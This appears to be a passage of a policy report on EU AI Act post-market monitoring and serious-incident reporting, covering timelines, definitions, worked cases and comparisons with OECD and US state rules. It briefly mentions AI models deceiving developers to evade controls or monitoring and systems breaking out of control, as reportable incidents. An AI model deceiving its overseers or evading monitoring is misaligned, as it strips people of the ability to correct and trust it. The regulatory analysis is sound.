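# Serious-incident reporting and post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act, and whether they could yield common reliability metrics

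## What are the EU's monitoring and reporting duties, and when do they apply?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. Companies that sell certain kinds of AI must keep collecting evidence of how a system performs after it goes on sale (post-market monitoring) and must tell public authorities when it leads to serious harm (serious-incident reporting). Both duties have precedents in older EU law on products such as medical devices.

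The Act is structured as a product-safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or toys in the EU must check that the product meets legal requirements before selling it, declare that it does, and remain responsible for it afterwards. National inspectors can order a fix or a recall. The Act applies the same approach to AI, with obligations that increase with the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels: banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk systems; systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots; and everything else. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the drafting-stage estimate that about 85% of AI systems would fall into the last group. The monitoring and reporting duties for AI systems apply only to the high-risk level.

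An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment before sale. An example is software that keeps a surgical robot within safe limits. The second is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas and include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and border control.

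The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems.

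The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. These are broadly capable models, such as the ones behind chatbots, on which companies build many different products. (Under the Act, a model is a component and becomes a system only with further parts, such as a user interface.) In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), widened the Office's remit. The Office now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It will also receive the serious-incident reports about high-risk systems in its charge, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities still supervise AI in regulated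 products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even when a company builds the system on its own model.

### The three duties, and why someone might want numbers from them

Under the monitoring duty in Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The provider must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data normally stay with the provider.

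Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment.

Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are models subject to extra obligations because of their capabilities or reach. These providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.

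These duties could in principle produce two kinds of metric. A reliability metric measures how often a system performs as required under stated conditions of use, such as the share of chest scans that a diagnostic tool reads correctly in ordinary hospital work. A harm metric measures how much injury, loss or rights violation a system causes per unit of use, such as the number of wrongful loan refusals per 100,000 applications. A system can do well on one metric and badly on the other. For example, a diagnostic tool that errs often is unreliable but does little harm in a clinic where a radiologist catches nearly every error, while a tool that errs once in a million uses might be highly reliable and still cause a death.

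EU reports could plausibly supply such metrics, because the reporting rules include common definitions and aim for international alignment, which a statistician would want first. Much of what outsiders know about an AI system comes from tests before release, and evidence from actual use tends to stay inside the company. The Act would require every provider of a high-risk system to report incidents, using one legal definition across 27 countries and a common template. In an October note, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called the reporting duty the core of the EU's post-market surveillance for AI. It added that the EU also aims to align reporting with the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also sets statistical standards.

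When the Commission opened its consultation on draft guidance, it gave the aims of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). The law firm Freshfields drew much the same list from the draft in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Measurement is not among these aims, and a reporting system can meet them all without anyone computing an incident rate, so any common metrics would be a by-product.

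### The timetable after the Omnibus

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. By late 2025, the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late, and many national authorities were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start once it had confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, with fixed dates by which they would apply regardless. Parliament and Council dropped that condition and kept only the fixed dates. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original start date for Annex III uses.

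| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, including Article 55 reports |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date of the Act; enforcement starts, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission's deadline for guidance and a template on the monitoring plan |
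| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products (12 months late) |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The delay applied only to the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the largest general-purpose models, including reporting, stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review's summary of the changes. So from August 2025 to December 2027, the only serious-incident reports that anyone clearly has to file concern general-purpose models, and they go to one office in Brussels.

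Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A year later, around the time the Omnibus was published, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points. These were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain subject to final national decisions. In many countries, a provider would therefore have had trouble finding out where to report an incident involving a high-risk system.

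### Do Articles 72 and 73 already apply?

The amended Article 113, which fixes the dates, postpones Sections 1, 2, and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections classify systems as high-risk, set the requirements for them, and contain most of the obligations of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which no provision postpones, and the general application date is still 2 August 2026, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stressed in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Read literally, the Act has therefore required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents since August 2026, even though Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has no legal effect yet.

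One response is to read the text literally. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, does this, treating Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026. On this reading, the Omnibus brought both duties forward by a year for Annex I products, although it was meant to give manufacturers more time. The original Article 113 delayed Article 6(1), the Annex I route, "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027, and those obligations clearly included monitoring and reporting. The new wording delays only the three sections of Chapter III.

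In December 2025, before the Omnibus became law, the Commission answered a question from member states' delegates about how the postponement would affect provisions outside Chapter III. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) states that no AI system counts as high-risk as long as Article 6 does not apply. Obligations elsewhere in the Act "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is subject to them. Articles 72 and 73 would therefore apply without yet binding anyone.

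The Commission's slides for a Council working party are the closest thing to an official answer, but they aren't binding. Their example is Article 86, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, not the reporting duty. The slides also concern the proposal rather than the final law, though the final law postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning seems to still apply.

Other public bodies treat the reporting duty itself as postponed. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gave serious-incident reporting the same two starting dates as the high-risk rules, December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS described the whole legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation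 of the EU AI Act* is compatible with either view. Its list of what authorities enforce from August 2026 covers general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy, but not high-risk monitoring or incidents. The law firm Reed Smith listed the same four items in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

If the duties do not yet apply, or apply but do not yet cover any systems, a provider has nothing to report. On a stricter reading, a hiring tool is already high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list, whatever the status of Article 6, so its provider should be reporting now. One argument for this reading is that the legislators chose their words with some care. They exempted a single paragraph, Article 6(5), from the delay, and could easily have added Articles 72 and 73 to the postponed provisions.

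The rest of the Omnibus counts against a start date of August 2026. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due in September 2027, which makes very little sense if the duty began in August 2026 but is reasonable if it takes effect in December 2027. Machinery, which the Omnibus moves to separate legislation, is to get its own version of Articles 72 and 73 by 2 August 2028, and the European Parliament and Council gave alignment with the start of the relevant high-risk rules as a reason for that date. The strongest argument is the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2), which exempts any high-risk system that reaches the market before Chapter III applies from nearly the entire Act, not just Chapter III. A hiring tool on sale today would therefore be exempt from Article 73 even if Article 73 were in full effect.

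On this evidence, very likely no provider has to file an Article 73 report before 2 December 2027. This is not settled, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission's final Article 73 guidance would be the obvious place for it to state its position clearly, but that guidance had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the matter.

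### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111(2) matters well beyond this dispute, because it will decide who reports once the duties do bite. High-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the rules apply stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026. It now moves with the delay, to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products, as a Bavarian business association set out in vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). (The Commission's own *Frequently Asked Questions* still carried the old date in its answer on this point after the Omnibus.)

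The exemption applies to a type and model, so it covers later copies too. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that a provider that lawfully markets one unit before the cutoff date can keep selling units of the same design afterwards with no additional obligations. If a vendor launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and sells it to a single employer, every employer who buys the unchanged tool later, even in 2032, also gets an exempt system. If the tool discriminates against a class of applicants, the vendor has no duty under Article 73 to report it. A rival that launches in January 2028 has all the duties from its first sale.

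The size of the exempt group depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", the term for changes that call for a new conformity assessment. Replacing the underlying model presumably qualifies and fixing a bug presumably doesn't, but many common changes are harder to classify, such as retraining on fresh data, changing a threshold or adding a feature. The concept of a "unit" is also hard to apply to software that a company runs on its own servers and updates for all customers at once. Vendors that rebuild their products every few months may lose the exemption quickly. A vendor with a stable credit-scoring model has good reason to leave it unchanged, and the delay has given all vendors 12 to 16 more months to get a design onto the market before the cut-off.

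Compulsory reporting on Annex III uses will therefore cover almost no systems when it starts in December 2027, and will expand only as providers launch new products or redesign old ones. A full year of data from even that small group would not exist before the end of 2028. The group will also be unrepresentative, since the systems with the longest record of use are the most likely to be exempt. If the number of reports rises in 2029, part of the rise will come from more systems entering the scheme. Analysts would need to know how many systems were in scope each year before treating the rise as a sign that AI has become less safe.

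Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems are redesigned. That should cover older tools for tasks such as assessing welfare claims or asylum applications, where a good share of the possible rights violations would occur. The deadline for AI components of the EU's own large-scale databases is 31 December 2030.

### Machinery moves to its own law

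Whether Articles 72 and 73 apply directly to a product covered by Annex I depends on which of the annex's two sections lists the law governing that product. Section A covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and the AI Act applies to them directly, alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B laws, which include vehicles, trains and aircraft. The EU is to write the corresponding requirements into each sector's legislation instead.

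The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Manufacturers had complained that the AI Act overlapped with the new Machinery Regulation, and the legislators accepted that the two might conflict. A factory robot with an AI safety component will therefore never come under Article 73 directly. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation) that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and, specifically, Articles 72 and 73, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, therefore treats machinery separately from the other Annex I products, even though the date is the same.

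Machinery thus keeps some form of monitoring and reporting, which the Omnibus does not guarantee for the rest of Section B. For those other products, the European Parliament and Council referred only to sector laws incorporating requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, the design and documentation rules. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission may relax many AI Act obligations where the sector's own law protects people equally well, but Articles 72 and 73 are not among them.

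The Omnibus also shrinks the Annex I group by narrowing the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. From August 2028, direct Article 73 reports about products will come mainly from medical devices and a few smaller categories, again only for designs that are new or significantly changed. Industrial robots, for which injuries and operating hours are both fairly easy to count, will fall under whatever reporting rules the Commission writes for them. Authorities could easily pool the two sets of reports if the Commission copies the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and its reporting template. If it instead adapts them to machinery-sector practice, injuries from industrial robots and surgical robots will be recorded separately, under different definitions.

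## What counts as a serious incident, and who decides?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Act leaves most of these terms vague or undefined. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism of this from companies trying to build reporting procedures around the definition. The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025. The Commission took comments until 7 November and asked in particular for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting regimes. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, and Interoperable Europe, an EU portal, listed incident reporting among the Commission's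 planned guidance for 2026. But Latvijas Banka still listed the document as a draft in August 2026, and there is no sign of a final version as of late November. The readings below are therefore proposals, and the draft still has empty brackets where some of the examples should be.

### The trigger and the causal link

The Act does not define "incident" on its own, and incidents that are not serious do not have to be reported. Based on how other EU laws use the word, the European Commission takes it to mean an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction occurs when a function does not work as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions. Its examples of both are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary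 downtime and unexpected behaviour.

This is a low bar, and it is unclear how it applies to errors the provider has announced in advance. Suppose a vendor documents that its scan reader misses 6 tumours in 100. When the tool misses one, it is performing as documented, so it has not malfunctioned under the documentation test. But the miss is also a misclassification, and the Commission lists misclassifications without an exception for expected ones. The wider reading, which counts expected misses, seems more likely to prevail, since nobody intends a scan reader to miss tumours. If it does, a tool that meets its specification can still cause serious incidents, and will cause more as more hospitals use it.

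Under the Commission's but-for test, an incident caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred, in the form it took, without the incident. The provider doesn't need to be certain of this causal link, only to find it likely.

An AI system can indirectly cause a serious incident by influencing a human decision. In the Commission's examples, a physician misdiagnoses a patient because the system misread an image, and a lender refuses a loan because a credit score wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. This reading is broad, but a narrower one would leave very little to report among the Annex III uses, because software for hiring, lending or welfare mostly affects people through other people's decisions.

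The Commission would count only cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose, or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. It would exclude harm that stems from users' unexpected errors. Over-reliance is difficult to classify under this rule. A doctor who accepts a system's wrong reading without looking at the scan has made an error, but a predictable one. The Act's rules on human oversight mention the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, called automation bias, so a provider would struggle to call it unexpected.

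### The four harms

The Commission adapted its list of serious harms to health from EU guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, hospital admission or a longer hospital stay, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant parts of daily life. It also includes medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. A patient who recovers completely may therefore still have suffered serious harm.

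Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) object in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that "serious harm" assumes a measurable threshold, which developers do not have. The Commission's list partly addresses this objection, since a hospital knows whether it admitted someone, though the developer usually doesn't.

Disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. Seriousness is easy to show, because the Commission's examples include any "disruption in social and economic activities", but irreversibility is much harder. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption are damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, the permanent loss of records such as civil registries, a substation that would take years to replace, and the loss of a satellite. A regional blackout that engineers fix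 within a day would not qualify, whatever it cost, unless it killed or seriously injured someone.

Where other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on an Annex III system, Article 73 requires reports only of rights infringements. The Commission applies this limit to much of finance and to all the infrastructure systems in Annex III, because EU laws on resilience and cybersecurity already cover the infrastructure sectors. If an AI system permanently disabled a substation, that would be a serious incident under Article 3(49), but the provider would not have to report it under Article 73. In one of the Commission's examples, a system allocates power cuts using a proxy for household income and so cuts off poor districts more often. The provider would have to report that as a rights infringement.

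Much therefore depends on the rights category, where the Commission departs furthest from the text. The word "serious" appears in the other three categories but not in this one. On a literal reading, any breach of EU law that protects a fundamental right would count, even if it affected only one person. The Commission rejects this reading, arguing that the duty covers only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. It would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scorer that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular backgrounds.

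The Commission doesn't specify how many people must be affected for an incident to count as large-scale. It could have set a number. Gomez and colleagues note that EU rules on IT failures at financial firms use thresholds such as 10% of users or 100,000 clients. The draft is also somewhat inconsistent, because its section on causation uses the example of a refused loan, which concerns one person and would not meet the large-scale test. The example is presumably meant only to illustrate the causal link, but a provider could easily read it as a case to report.

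For property, the main test is whether the damage leaves the object unfit for its intended use. Cost is not decisive, but the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, so a €1,500 repair to a €40,000 machine would not count. The Commission also lists cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on damage as factors. For the environment, it refers to two existing directives, on environmental liability and environmental crime, under which the size, duration and reversibility of the damage matter.

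### Three cases

Suppose a CV-sorting tool passes 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. Nobody intended this, so it is at least unexpected behaviour. The tool is an indirect cause of the women's exclusion because the employer interviews only the candidates the tool passes. The Commission lists exclusion by gender as an example of a reportable infringement, so this is a serious incident if the tool has many users.

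Such an infringement is hard to detect. An employer with 50 applicants of each sex would see 15 men and 10 women get through, a gap that chance alone produces fairly often. With 5,000 of each, the figures would be 1,500 and 1,000, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Only the vendor can pool data on that scale, and only if its customers share applicants' sex and qualifications. The vendor must then also decide whether the gap is lawful. EU equality law, which binds the employer, can permit a criterion that disadvantages one group if the criterion serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. According to Gomez and colleagues, a working trigger would need a map of all the relevant obligations, a test for infringement of each one, and indicators that a developer could observe in its own data.

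Suppose a diagnostic aid marks a scan as clear, the doctor agrees, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for eight months. The misclassification meets the trigger, and the Commission's examples of indirect causation include a nearly identical case. The but-for test depends on what the doctor would have seen unaided. The tool probably caused the delay if the tumour was plain to see, but probably didn't if most radiologists would have missed it too. The harm is serious if the delay leads to major surgery or a longer hospital stay.

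Yet the provider would generally not report this case under Article 73. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, and for medical devices the article requires reports only of rights infringements, such as discrimination. The provider would instead report the injury through the separate system for medical devices. Article 73 reports will therefore mostly leave out the standard example of a serious AI incident.

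In the third case, an emergency-room triage tool ranks a stroke patient as low priority, and a nurse notices and moves the patient to the front. The tool malfunctioned, but nobody suffered harm, so there is no serious incident and nothing to report, even if the same fault is present in 200 other hospitals. The outcome changes if the nurse notices an hour later and the patient needs extra treatment to avoid lasting damage, because preventive treatment counts as serious harm. (If the tool is itself a medical device, that report again goes through the device system.)

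### Who applies the definition

Parliament and Council wrote the definition, and the Commission's non-binding guidance will explain it. The provider applies it first. If the vendor of the CV tool concludes that the tool's gap is too small to be "large scale", it won't file a report, and the authority may never learn that there was a question. Deployers must also tell the authority about serious incidents they identify, but an employer with 100 applicants is unlikely to identify this one.

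General-purpose models provide an example because their reporting duty is already in force, although a separate code sets their thresholds. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies deciding how, when and what to report after their systems break out of control. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, which the AI Office already knew about. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require a report.

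For high-risk systems, national authorities will be the first to question providers' judgments about which incidents are serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early commentary on the Act, asked how anyone could assess the threshold uniformly. Without final guidance, the 27 member states may well interpret it differently. A provider that contests a penalty can go to a national court, which can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

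The large-scale test is the part of the draft most vulnerable to such a challenge. A claimant would argue that the legislators wrote "serious" three times and deliberately left it out the fourth time. The Commission would answer that the defined term is "serious incident", and that a duty to report every individual breach would overwhelm the authorities. The Commission has the better practical argument, but it has added a condition that is not in the Act. A court could reasonably accept a severity test but reject the requirement of scale, in which case a single grave incident, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, would be reportable. The duties will very likely not start until December 2027, so a ruling is years away.

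### How the OECD, California and New York define incidents

The EU definition closely follows one that the OECD published in 2024. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development or use of an AI system could cause harm. An AI incident is an event in which it did cause harm, of any severity, and a serious AI incident is one in which the harm was grave.

The EU and OECD definitions differ in three ways that matter for combining their data. The OECD counts a human rights violation as a serious incident only if the violation is itself serious, and the Commission's narrow reading brings the EU closer to that position. The OECD also counts harm to communities, which the EU leaves out. Finally, the OECD covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, while the EU requires an incident or malfunction. The OECD definition therefore clearly covers a system that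 does harm while working as its makers intended, but the EU definition only arguably does.

American state laws on the largest AI models take another approach. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four events the term covers. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which Gomez and colleagues put at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way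 that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Deception of that kind is reportable even if nobody has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version of that law tied incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | How severe must it be? | Rights violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hazard (OECD) | No | Any potential harm | Potential ones |
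| AI incident (OECD) | Yes | Any | Yes, including labour and intellectual property rights |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | Yes | Death or serious harm | Only serious ones |
| Serious incident (EU) | Yes | Death or serious harm | Yes; large-scale ones only, in the Commission's draft |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53, RAISE) | Yes, except for deception of the developer | One injury after weight theft or loss of control; otherwise catastrophic | No |

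The state laws define incidents more broadly than the EU does on deception, but much more narrowly on most other things. A biased hiring tool could never produce a critical safety incident under the state laws, however many applicants it rejected. Gomez and colleagues describe a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but still falls below both catastrophic thresholds. The EU and American definitions therefore overlap only slightly, mostly in their coverage of disasters.

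### The dispute over near misses and minor incidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the stroke patient whom the nurse moved in time. Neither the EU nor California has a general duty to report near misses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found the same gap across the countries they studied, along with a lack of rules for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. (Schwab is also among the authors of the stress-testing paper, so the two are not independent.)

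Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have argued for a much wider duty, with mandatory reporting of all incidents, regardless of severity, and of near misses. The usual argument for including near misses is that they reveal a fault before it hurts someone. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

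Gomez and colleagues add an argument more specific to AI. A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon, or discover that someone has copied the model's weights, without ever learning what happened next. Whoever later sees the injury may not know that a model was involved. A rule that requires reports only after harm is confirmed can therefore fail even if everyone obeys it. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem in public health by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox at once, whether or not it has spread.

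Small harms that accumulate are a separate problem. Users of the chatbot Grok's image generator made sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and all of them together 4 or 5. They criticise the EU AI Act for treating incidents one at a time. Their criticism seems right for injuries and property damage, but less so for violations of rights, where the Commission's large-scale test requires a provider to look at the pattern across many people.

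Gomez and colleagues applied their own eight-criterion framework to ten incidents. They classified five as needing international escalation, two as warranting an alert, and three as needing no international response. One of the alerts was a near miss at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done a great deal with the same access. The exercise shows that a near-miss criterion can catch such a case. It doesn't show how many cases the EU rule would miss, because the sample is tiny, the authors chose it, and they tested their own framework rather than the Act's.

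The main objection to wider reporting is the burden on companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read each report. The Commission uses the same concern to justify its narrow reading of the rights category. If a tool reads 200,000 scans a year and radiologists overrule it on 1% of them, that one product would generate 2,000 near misses a year. An authority would learn nothing from most of them except that the tool makes mistakes and doctors catch them. Near misses are also hard to define, and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an open question.

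Advocates of wider reporting have several replies, most of which would not require every incident to be reported. One is a short list of events that must always be reported, as smallpox cases must be. Gomez and colleagues propose listing help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its model. They would include other near misses only if harm was narrowly averted and the event revealed a fault that could affect other systems or countries. Another option is to group small incidents by root cause, as EU financial firms already must for IT failures, so that 2,000 overruled scans with the same underlying fault would need only one report.

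A more ambitious approach is to report changes in the rate of errors or complaints. An AI provider could track these against a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. Gomez and colleagues concede that this needs agreed categories of harm and far more data than anyone outside the companies now has.

The burden objection seems decisive against a duty to report every corrected error, but weak against a duty to report a short list of dangerous events, which would produce few reports. Disagreement about the cases in between is partly about the purpose of reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals differ, and even conflict, in their design and policy goals. An authority that wants early warning needs reports before harm occurs, while one that mainly wants to hold companies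 to account can wait until afterward. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes near-miss coverage among six criteria for comparing countries' reporting systems.

Adding near misses would take an amendment, not just Commission guidance, because Article 3(49) requires that a harm has followed. Until then, a failure that someone catches in time will appear only in the provider's own monitoring data, and only if the provider's plan calls for recording it.

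## What must providers monitor once a high-risk system is in use?

The monitoring duty is much wider than the reporting duty because it applies whether or not a system has hurt anyone. Under the Act, the purpose of monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. This involves finding faults to fix, but the definition doesn't mention measuring how common they are.

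### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act first requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Act gives no scale for proportionality, but presumably a triage tool in 200 hospitals needs closer monitoring than an exam scorer at one university.

The provider must collect performance data "actively and systematically", so just waiting for customers to complain would not comply. The duty lasts for the system's lifetime, which presumably runs until the last customer stops using it, even if the provider stopped selling it years earlier. *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, supports this reading.

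Providers must keep checking that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Article 15 makes them declare figures for accuracy. If radiologists start approving every reading from a scan tool within two seconds, human oversight has probably failed, even if the tool is as accurate as ever.

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hospital example that shows how hard this can be. One vendor's tool estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second vendor's ward-monitoring tool uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds, which are tighter for high-risk patients. The first vendor then recalibrates its tool on newer data, which makes it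 more accurate for elderly patients. The ward tool now receives risk classes that mean something slightly different from those it was tested on, and it may start to miss patients who are getting worse. The first vendor's data would show an improvement, and the second vendor has little reason to look for a problem because it has changed nothing. The hospital is best placed to see both tools, but Article 72 binds only providers.

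The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement deployers, meaning data on criminal matters whose disclosure could jeopardise proceedings. The vendor of a face-recognition tool may therefore lack much of the evidence on false matches, since the investigation often shows whether a match was right.

The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which the provider prepares before sale and must show to the authorities on request. For most Annex III uses, the provider also does its own conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), so quite possibly no outsider reads the plan until something has gone wrong.

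### Where the data come from

The main source of monitoring data is the system's own logs. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, and help deployers monitor the system's operation. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

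Providers of other systems decide for themselves what to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging each output along with information about how the system produced it. Engineers can then trace the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and detect drift, which occurs when the data a system receives in use diverge from the data used to develop it. A draft European standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (iTeh Standards, 2026), might make records more uniform.

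Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. If a hospital runs a tool on its own computers, the hospital will usually hold the logs, and neither article requires it to send them to the vendor. This matters for any future metric because calculating an incident rate requires knowing how often people used the system, and logs are the natural place to count that.

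Deployers are the second source. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must monitor the system following the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority. Police forces that use face recognition on recorded footage must also report that use to the authorities each year, though one report may cover several deployments.

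A provider that writes vague instructions will therefore get little useful data back. The draft standard partly addresses this. If a provider cannot detect faults without the deployer's help, it must include monitoring requirements in the instructions where they are needed to reduce risk. It must also consider recommending tools and skills for the monitoring.

The third source is complaints, which the draft standard defines as claims that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm. The standard requires providers to gather complaints, where applicable, along with information from users and authorities. People can only complain about an AI system if they know about it. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but Article 26 does not require deployers to say who made the system.

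### A credit-scoring tool, from log entry to repair

Suppose a software firm sells a credit-scoring tool to ten banks and runs it on its own servers. For each loan application, the tool logs the time, the bank, the software version, the applicant's data and the score. The banks refuse applicants who score below a cut-off. Under its monitoring plan, the firm tracks the share of applicants below the cut-off at each bank and investigates if that share moves by more than 3 percentage points in a month.

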